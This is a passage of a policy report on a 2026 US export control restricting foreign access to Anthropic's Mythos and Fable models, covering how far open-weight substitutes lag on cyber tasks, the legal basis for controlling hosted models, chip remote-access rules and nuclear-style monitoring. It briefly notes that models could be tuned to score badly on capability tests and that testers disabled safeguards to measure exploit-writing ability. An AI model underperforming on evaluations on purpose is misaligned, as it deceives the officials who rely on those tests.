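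How long a government waits for a refused model, and how long it waits for a substitute, depend on who is asking and for what. ENISA was still waiting for Mythos in August, well after the June controls ended. For finding the flaws in Amazon's report, a substitute was probably available immediately, because Anthropic found that weaker models could identify them too. Michael Aaron Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) makes a broader version of this point, noting that the June order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In a British test, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed the same attack more often, so an agency that switched to GPT-5.5 would have had a weaker tool, but without a wait.

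The rule covers a single model. If a supplier releases a better model every three months and substitutes always arrive six months later, a government that is refused every time stays two models behind while the refusals continue. Supporters of refusal can fairly call that a lasting disadvantage, even though the government can get a substitute for any one model within six months.

The rule also leaves out the time a government needs to start using a substitute once it appears. Staff have to connect it to their own systems and check its answers. If this takes two months longer than it would have with the refused model, the delay can grow by the same amount. The government also needs chips. An open-weight model is free to download, but running a large one for a whole ministry takes a lot of computing capacity, which a country without its own has to rent.

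The government also has to trust the substitute. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary tests may not detect. A defence ministry that shares this worry may reject a Chinese model that matches the American one on every benchmark, and so wait longer for a substitute than the benchmarks suggest.

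Finally, the rule gives equal weight to every day. Losing a model for 18 days in a quiet June is a nuisance for most ministries, but at the start of a war it could mean that the enemy finds a flaw in a power grid before engineers do.

### How far behind the substitutes are

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and most of the best closed ones American, so measurements of one gap largely measure the other. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 with a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

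p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks for the date when the leading American models had the same ability as the Chinese one. On its scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high.

How far DeepSeek's V4 Pro appears to trail American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models about two months old. CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, found it level with GPT-5, then about eight months old.

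Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is generous to open-weight models because they can count as caught up while still scoring lower. If they have to score higher, the lag grows to six months.

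Two later studies looked at GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June, four days into the suspension. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared it with older American models, overall and on cyber tasks alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only cyber. The institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks and some longer simulated attacks on networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the newest measurement, from October, which is of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

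| Tester | Date (2026) | Open-weight model | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including cyber | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May | Best available each day | General benchmarks | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Four fields, including cyber | About 6 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | About 4 |
| UK AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | 4 on short tasks, almost 7 on long attacks |
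| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber only | 6 to 7 |

These figures could be wrong in either direction. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them. Epoch thinks its general estimate of the gap is probably too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests and American companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

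It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so its July result showed that open models had narrowed it. But in late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap might grow to nine months. Tighter American rules had cut Chinese developers off from chips they were renting elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases as a result. American companies had also made it harder for others to train models on their models' answers.

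The engineer Sebastian Raschka finds a smaller gap by comparing each open-weight model with publicly released closed models on one fixed general index. In his figures to 3 December, reported in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, most open models were two to six months behind at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days. But Raschka leaves out models that were never released to the public, so his figures are little help to a foreign agency that wants Mythos.

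### Why a general score can mislead

A model can score well in general and still lag far behind in an ability that governments restrict, such as hacking. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard on its release in July, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to the National Law Review. British and American testers then had it and other models write exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

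The result was preliminary. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. This makes the comparison fair for a government that wants a restricted model, since the public version would have blocked some of the work.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training on another model's answers, may explain part of the difference. A developer can copy how a public model writes ordinary software, but if that model refuses to write exploits, the developer has to build that skill itself.

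Still, the restricted ability does not always lag further behind than overall ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leading American models on cyber than overall. The gap also depends on the kind of cyber work. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But in CAISI's July report, it scored 21% on the Chrome exploits, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview.

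If that pattern held, it would strengthen the case for refusal, because a foreign agency could already use an open model to find and repair flaws in its systems but would have to wait longer for one that exploits flaws as well as Mythos does. The pattern may not last. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

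The latest general comparisons are even weaker evidence on this question. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst's October calculation that the best Chinese model trailed the American leader by only 3% on LiveBench, a general benchmark, with 81.1 points to 83.4. Epoch's estimate of the gap in cyber capability that month was six to seven months. LiveBench is therefore the wrong test for an official to cite when arguing that refusing to supply Mythos is pointless.

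### Whether customers switch

Chinese open-weight models have many users. In mid-2026 they handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, according to the National Law Review. Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded more than a billion times. But people use OpenRouter to compare and switch between models, and the figure leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The download count doesn't measure how much people used the models afterward.

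Nor did most of these users switch because an American supplier had refused them. The House committee found that Chinese models are widely used across the American economy, where customers can buy Claude or GPT, and attributed this to their low cost, easy customisation and nearly equal performance. Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026) that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper alternative.

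The difference in cost can be large. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro did not get as far into the attack, so price alone makes it look better than it is, but that might not matter to a finance ministry that only wants to summarise documents.

Good substitutes have also become available only recently. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding tasks as closed models. The latter two came out in the weeks around the suspension, so if use of Chinese models rose afterwards, it would be hard to tell how much of the rise came from fear of an American cut-off and how much from better products.

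Ministers' statements after June need to be separated from what their agencies did. Emmanuel Macron's warning about American AI was a prediction about customers, and his promise of more money for French AI was an intention. France's decision to replace Palantir was firmer, but it concerns data-analysis software and moves the work to a French company. ENISA took GPT-6 Astra and tried Mistral's models, but it still wanted Mythos 5 and accepted it when Anthropic finally provided it. None of these cases involved a contract for a Chinese model. ENISA's case suggests that when one American company holds back, another American company may be the first to benefit, so a refusal by only one supplier delays a government very little.

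National model programmes offer better evidence of what governments will accept. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think was built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's SEA-LION project moved to a Qwen base. These choices show that two governments friendly to Washington had no objection in principle to a Chinese base when it was free and good enough. South Korea reportedly dropped the company Naver from its national programme because Naver had relied on components trained elsewhere. American models underlie more than a third of the national projects that start from an open model. The Emirati, Singaporean and Korean decisions all came before June 2026, so they cannot be reactions to the suspension.

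### American satellites after 1999

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built communications satellite crashed just after take-off. Engineers from the satellite's manufacturer, Loral, helped to investigate. A congressional committee later concluded that Loral and another American company, Hughes, while investigating failed launches, had given China knowledge that could improve its missiles. Congress responded by treating commercial communications satellites as munitions. From March 1999 manufacturers needed State Department licences to export them, even to allies, under much stricter rules.

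The change effectively stopped Chinese rockets from launching satellites with controlled American parts. The French company Alcatel then designed a satellite that it said contained none, and a Chinese rocket launched the first, Apstar 6, in April 2005. By the delay rule, the refusal caused a delay of about six years. In 2013, however, the State Department concluded that such satellites did contain American microelectronics. The American supplier agreed to pay $8 million, and Alcatel's successor gave up the product line.

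American makers lost business well beyond China, because customers in friendly countries could avoid the paperwork by buying from European suppliers. How much they lost is disputed. In 2012 the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, estimated the loss at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. In an earlier survey by the Air Force and the Commerce Department, American space companies blamed export controls for about $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or roughly $600 million a year.

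The two figures cover different years and companies, and, more importantly, nobody knows what American makers would have sold under the old rules. Their sales in the late 1990s included dozens of satellites for the Iridium and Globalstar telephone networks, both of which went bankrupt. Demand then fell after the telecommunications crash, and European makers were improving anyway. The controls probably cost American companies a good deal, but the industry's figure is best read as an upper estimate. Congress allowed most communications satellites to return to ordinary export rules from 2014, but not for exports to China.

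AI companies that lose foreign customers could argue that they are worse off than satellite makers were, since a rival needs months to match a model, while Alcatel needed years to launch its satellite. Cody prefers the example of encryption software, which the United States also treated as a munition until 1996, when it moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export controls. Exporters still needed licences for most strong encryption until the government relaxed the rules in 2000, but Cody argues that published mathematics was impossible to contain. The comparison works well for open-weight models but less well for Mythos, because Anthropic has not published its weights.

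### Why defenders of refusal still want the delay

Supporters of refusal can accept that foreign states will eventually find substitutes and still think a delay of months is worthwhile. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, estimated the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Dario Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" to give them "breathing room" to slow down and make the technology safer.

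The argument is most convincing for software flaws, because repairs are permanent. Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 serious flaws in April, and software makers fix 800 of them before an open model can find the same flaws in October. An attacker who gets the open model then has 200 flaws to use instead of 1,000. UK AISI similarly describes this gap as time in which defenders with access to closed models can prepare.

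Delaying a foreign state helps only if someone uses the time, and officials who cannot say what they need the time for can always ask for more. It is also not obvious how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be, and nobody had a clear answer.

The effect of a refusal also depends on who is refused. In the example, six months without the model keeps a hostile intelligence service from using 800 flaws. But if an allied cyber agency is refused too, it gets the open model on the same day as its attackers, with no head start on its own repairs.

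Refusal can also speed up or delay the arrival of a substitute. A refused government may put money into a competitor, as Macron wants Europe to do with Mistral. European satellite makers gained customers in much the same way. But refusing an untrustworthy customer also stops it from distilling the model. The House committee attributed much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models, and Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Graphistry's claim remains unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios about it.

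Access to chips probably has a larger effect. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and Z.ai's reported postponements suggest that a chip shortage can hold back even a skilled developer. If so, a government that refuses to share a model but lets its rivals buy plenty of chips shortens the delay it hopes to gain.

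## Whether export law covers access to a model

A refusal can delay a foreign government only if officials have the legal power to stop the supplier. American export law plainly lets them block a shipment of chips, but it is much less clear whether they can block remote access to a model, and no court has ruled on the question.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover commodities, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A company exports an item by sending it out of the United States. Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country also counts, and is called a deemed export.

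Suppose Anthropic keeps a model's weights on a server in Virginia, and an analyst at ENISA's headquarters in Athens asks the model to check some code. Her code goes to Virginia and an answer comes back, but the weights stay on the server and she never sees them. If the controlled item is the model, it is hard to say what Anthropic exported. Anthropic did send the answer to Greece, but most answers contain nothing that export law controls.

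### The two grounds for the June directive

News Times quoted Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June as requiring an "individually-validated license". Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because BIS uses it to inform one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules would otherwise allow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department sends these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They usually concern particular customers, and public rules often follow. For example, Nvidia received one about its best processors in August 2022, and BIS published a general rule six weeks later.

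Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The wording supports his position, because it lists informing a person that a licence is required as an example of an interim control. But the controls are for technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the June controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He may be right about the letter itself, since an interim control would be pointless if it had to wait for a long review. That still leaves open who had identified Fable 5 as an essential emerging technology, and when.

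The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the letter raised this concern about China and Russia.

Opinions differed on whether this was enough. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A congressional letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, described his action as "a significant new application" of export powers.

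### What BIS had said about remote software

BIS had considered similar questions three times. In 2009 a company asked about renting computing power to foreign customers, and BIS answered that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In 2011 it decided that a cloud company did not need deemed-export licences for foreign administrators who might see customers' data, because the customers were the exporters. It reaffirmed its general position in 2014. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, note that all three opinions were still on the BIS website in June and that the industry relied on them. On that reading, the analyst in Athens receives a service, and Anthropic needs no licence to provide it.

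The government can answer that an agency may change its interpretation, but its better argument comes from the limits of the old opinions. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS saw no export as long as foreign users could not download the hosted software and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. But Mythos 5 writes code, and if it sends a working exploit to Athens, software has left the United States. Since 2022, American rules have covered some tools for breaking into computers and the technology for developing them.

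This argument is sound, but it supports a much smaller control than the one Lutnick imposed. A Greek user who asks Fable 5 to translate a menu receives nothing that BIS controls. Even the intrusion rules exempt technology exchanged to report a flaw or respond to an attack, which is most of what ENISA would want. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest a narrow reading of the directive, in which BIS was trying to control the models' offensive output and not claiming power over AI models in general. A licence requirement written that way would have been easier to defend in court but much harder for Anthropic to apply, because it would have had to sort answers as well as users.

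### What the model is "required" for

The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A drawing of a centrifuge, for example, is controlled because a manufacturer needs it to make the centrifuge. Mayer Brown's lawyers object that Lutnick never named any item that people need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use. They also believe Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

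It is hard to argue that Mythos is necessary for writing exploits, the obvious candidate, because people wrote them long before the model existed.

Officials could avoid the problem by calling the model software, since software in the United States falls under the regulations whatever its purpose. But a deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, and the regulations expressly exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A foreign student in Boston who chats with Fable 5 sees neither the source code nor the weights, so it is hard to identify anything Anthropic has released to her.

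The directive had its strongest legal basis when applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers, because some of them can read the code and may be able to access the weights. They were among the first people Lutnick exempted, on 26 June.

### A worldwide ban based on a list of countries

Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog finds it odd that Lutnick relied on this section to cut off foreigners everywhere, and adds that he did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

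The government's best reply is that the section deals with diversion. BIS can require a licence for goods going to Lisbon if it thinks they will end up in Moscow, and a login is easier to pass on than physical goods. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that public reports about the models' offensive abilities give the fear of foreign intelligence services some factual basis. The diversion argument supports requiring licences for unverified accounts and doubtful resellers, but it does not explain why GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, needed one, unless officials thought it would share its access with Russia.

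BIS has restricted exports of AI software before, by a different method. In January 2020 it published a control on certain software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images, and required a licence for every country except Canada. It placed the software in a temporary category for new technologies that it has not yet classified. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest using the same category for AI models, once officials know which technical features worry them. If BIS published such a control, OpenAI and Google, and not only Anthropic, would know whether they needed a licence.

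A neighbouring rule, section 744.6, addresses the stated fear better than the one Lutnick cited. It forbids Americans to support the military intelligence services of the listed countries without a licence. Support includes services, so the rule can apply even if nothing crosses a border. It would have covered a Russian military hacker using Mythos 5, but not ENISA, a Canadian programmer or the student in Boston.

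### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026 the U.S. House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let BIS control remote access as well as exports. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the sponsors were worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips in offshore data centres. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from a different location, if the commerce secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Both the person who gains access and the company that provides it could face penalties.

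Opponents of the June directive ask why Congress would need to grant this power if BIS already had it. The question is especially awkward for BIS because, according to WilmerHale's lawyers, the agency had pressed for the bill.

But a court might not give the argument much weight. In a 1990 pensions case, the Supreme Court called a proposal that had not become law "a particularly dangerous ground" for interpreting an earlier statute. Agencies also ask for clear powers when they believe they already have unclear ones, because unclear powers are harder to defend in court.

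The bill would not have fully repaired the June directive. It adds "remote access" to many sections of the Export Control Reform Act but does not change section 4817, so BIS would have to rely on its general licensing powers for a model like Fable 5. The bill also applies only to items that export law already covers, so BIS would still have to say what kind of item a model is.

The Senate sent the bill to its banking committee. In late November, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) still described it as passed only by the House. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

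### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, was the only company known to have challenged the directive in court. It makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June. Legion sued in Washington on 23 June, and Anthropic did not join the case. Legion told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. It asked the court to set the directive aside, claiming among other things that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

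Legion would have had trouble winning even with good arguments about the old BIS opinions. Congress exempted most decisions under the act from the law that normally lets courts review agency decisions. Legion would probably have had to show that Lutnick had acted entirely outside his powers or had violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that he had misread a regulation.

The case never got that far. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and a week later Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. Lutnick conceded nothing about the law. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he said that a licence was "no longer required" for the export or deemed export of the models. The department could therefore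 send the same letter again, to Anthropic or anyone else.

### The November rule on remote computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security took a different approach to rented computing power in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November. The rule starts with hardware, requiring exporters to get a licence before supplying a foreign data centre that they know will rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under American arms embargoes. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

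The duty still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Norway starts renting that much capacity to a Chinese company two years from now, its owner or operator will need American permission, even if someone else imported the chips. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as an online shop's suggestions, but not anything that generates text, images or software.

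BIS measures computing power in units of total processing performance, or TPP. For a single chip,

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The limit is 12 million, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A customer reaches the limit with roughly 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which count for about 36,000 units each. WilmerHale's lawyers call the threshold notably low and note that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence by treating it as a small order.

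A Chinese company could not train a leading model on 760 H100s quickly enough to be useful. At 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for the Diffusion Rule's control on weights. But a finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fits on about 16 H100s, so the same 760 chips could run more than 40 copies at once.

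The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them, because BIS thinks traders there are more likely to pass chips on to prohibited buyers. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports.

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones and also claims that some of the rentals were already illegal. A 2023 rule restricted chips sent to third countries "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now says this covered chips whose computing power mainly went to a Chinese customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the idea that the ban existed for three years without anyone noticing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims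 about past arrangements contestable. Nvidia has nonetheless told customers that it will not sell to anyone who rents more than half of their graphics processors to Chinese companies, according to CNBC's reporting in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

The November rule controls chips according to who uses them, and it affects models only indirectly. It does not cover a foreign agency that logs into Mythos 5 on a server in Virginia, because nobody has exported the chips in that server. It would not cover ENISA even if the server were in Frankfurt, because neither Greece, where ENISA is based, nor Germany is under an arms embargo. Katten's lawyers note that the rule also covers a customer elsewhere who uses a data centre to train models for a Chinese company or to provide models to one.

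The rule has a stronger legal basis than the June directive because it is tied to exported hardware. WilmerHale's lawyers still doubt that BIS has authority for all of it, since parts appear to regulate the rental service itself.

| | June directive | November rule | Remote Access Security Act, as the House passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Two named models, including their use over a network | Advanced chips and servers | Remote use of items already under export law |
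| Who must get permission | Anthropic | The exporter, or later the owner or operator of the data centre | Whoever BIS specifies |
| Which users matter | Every foreign person | Companies based in Macau or embargoed countries, plus most recipients in five others | Foreign persons whose use could pose a serious risk |
| Status in early December 2026 | Withdrawn on 30 June | In force | Not passed by the Senate |

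When BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November, it also removed the control on model weights, which National Law Review (2026) identifies as classification 4E091. In June, the government had required a licence before a Canadian could use Fable 5 to draft a contract. Since November, an American company would probably not need a licence to deliver a closed model's weights to a friendly government, unless the model fell under another entry or BIS sent the company a letter requiring one. If only one of the two controls could survive, it should have been the one on weights, because nobody can recall weights after delivery.

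BIS can still regulate access to some models by attaching conditions to chip licences. According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, conditions introduced in January 2026 require checks that a buyer will not pass weights trained on the chips to unauthorised users, or give a military user remote access to models it has trained. Such conditions do not apply to a foreign government that already has its chips or never needed any.

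### Published weights

American export rules do not apply to most software and information that anyone can obtain freely. A company may therefore need a licence to share its model's weights with one foreign agency, but it generally does not need one to post them on the internet for everyone.

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this exception, in section 734.7, gave Anthropic a plausible way out in June. The argument is weak even for Fable 5, which Anthropic had offered to the public as a service, because the company had never published the software. The exception could not have helped with Mythos 5, which was restricted.

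BIS could narrow the exception for published material so that it no longer covers dangerous weights. It made a similar change in 2020 for files that let a 3D printer make the main part of a gun, so those files stay under export rules even after someone posts them online. Developers would argue that such a rule violated their freedom of speech. The rule also wouldn't affect weights that Chinese or French companies publish.

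### Arms-export law

Different rules apply when a company adapts a model for a foreign army. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the State Department licenses exports of weapons and military software. The act also covers "defense services", such as helping foreigners to design, modify or operate a weapon. If engineers trained a model to guide another country's missiles, they would need the department's approval even if the weights never left the United States.

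The department has applied this law to hacking. In September 2021, three former American intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle criminal charges over their work for a company in the United Arab Emirates. They had helped run hacking operations for the Emirati government, including some that took over phones without the owner clicking on anything. Prosecutors said this work was a defense service and the men had no license for it. Their previous employer, an American company, had held a license that forbade it to target Americans.

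If a hosted model did the same work for the same agency, the law would be less certain. The supplier might argue that it sold a general tool and did not assist the agency, just as a company that sells computers does not assist in everything its customers do with them. That defence would be weaker if the supplier's engineers had connected the model to the agency's systems or switched off the model's safeguards for this work.

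Congress could remove the doubt by putting the most capable models on the munitions list. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted to put communications satellites on that list in 1998 warns Congress not to repeat the mistake. He is writing about this year's proposals on chips, but his warning applies at least as well to general models, since most of their customers have nothing to do with war.

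### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's dual-use regulation of 2021 defines exporting to include making software or technology available electronically to people outside the Union. This comes closer to covering hosted access than the American definition does, though it is arguable whether software is "made available" to a user who never downloads it. The common control list matters more in practice. It covers certain intrusion tools, but its 2025 version had no entry for general AI models.

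National authorities decide on licences. If Mistral wanted to supply a ministry in Morocco, French officials would first check whether the package included anything on the list. They could also require a licence for an unlisted item meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for an unlisted surveillance tool that might be used for repression. A sale to a Greek ministry would not count as an export, because Greece is in the EU.

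China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers services as well as goods and technology, and applies when a Chinese organisation supplies a controlled item to a foreign one. Beijing could therefore restrict hosted access without having to resolve whether anything was transferred abroad, which is disputed under American law. The law also allows temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added technology for personalised recommendations to a separate list of restricted exports, which gave it a way to influence the sale. But China has let its developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and requiring a licence for hosted access does little to restrict a model that customers can download.

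### What a clear statute would have to define

A statute would have to treat model weights and the use of a running model separately, because a single rule for "AI models" would repeat the confusion of June. Congress could require a licence to deliver the weights of any model above a certain level of ability, and require one for hosted access only in narrower cases.

A law restricting access to models above a certain level of ability would have to specify how officials measure that ability. Tests are a better guide than the amount of computation used in training, but developers could tune a model to score badly, and officials would have to replace the tests often. Congress could list the abilities that matter, such as writing working exploits for well-defended software, and leave the tests to an agency that publishes its thresholds.

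The definition of a foreign user needs equal care. Screening by role suits people who can copy the weights, but officials can learn more from the employer and purpose of someone who only asks the model questions. An Indian engineer who defends an American hospital is a smaller risk than an American citizen working for a foreign spy agency, yet the deemed-export rule applies only to the engineer.

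When a Greek ministry buys Claude from a reseller and runs it through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic, Amazon and the reseller are all involved in providing access. Congress would have to make one of them responsible for the licence. The developer knows the model, but the reseller may be the only one that knows who the customer is. Congress would also have to define when a model's answer counts as an export in its own right, and protect people who report a software flaw to its maker in another country.

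Finally, Congress would have to limit the emergency power it gave officials, since an "is informed" letter has no fixed end date. Requiring officials to publish their reasons by a deadline would help only if a judge could review those reasons, so Congress would also have to allow the court challenges it barred in 2018.

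## Whether use can be supervised after a transfer

Officials have to find out whether a recipient complies with an AI licence, however carefully Congress words it. Governments already try to supervise nuclear material, weapons and spyware after a sale. In each case they can detect some kinds of breach much better than others, and they have often done little about the breaches they found.

### Counting plutonium

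Nuclear inspectors start with the operator's books. For each part of a plant, the operator records the opening stock, everything that came in or went out, and the closing stock. The IAEA calls any discrepancy material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors weigh and sample some of the material themselves. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

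The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the amount of material that might be enough for a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore check separated plutonium more often than fresh reactor fuel.

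Counting works best for solid items such as fuel rods. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, without anyone cheating. The cameras and seals are there partly to make up for that measurement error.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,400 facilities last year, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. But they need the host country's permission to enter, and they have not seen Iran's main nuclear sites since Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. In November 2026 the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards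 inspections*.

The IAEA's governing board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. When the council met in October, Russia and China, either of which could veto sanctions, voted against putting the matter on the agenda. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany could only accuse Iran of "stonewalling" at the board's next meeting.

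Even so, the inspectors know how much uranium they can no longer verify. Before the bombing, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, which contains some 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Nobody could give a similar figure for a missing AI model.

### Checking weapons

In end-use monitoring, the exporting state checks that the agreed user is using a delivered item for the agreed purpose. The United States has two main programmes for arms. The State Department's Blue Lantern covers commercial sales, and the Defense Department's Golden Sentry covers sales and gifts between governments.

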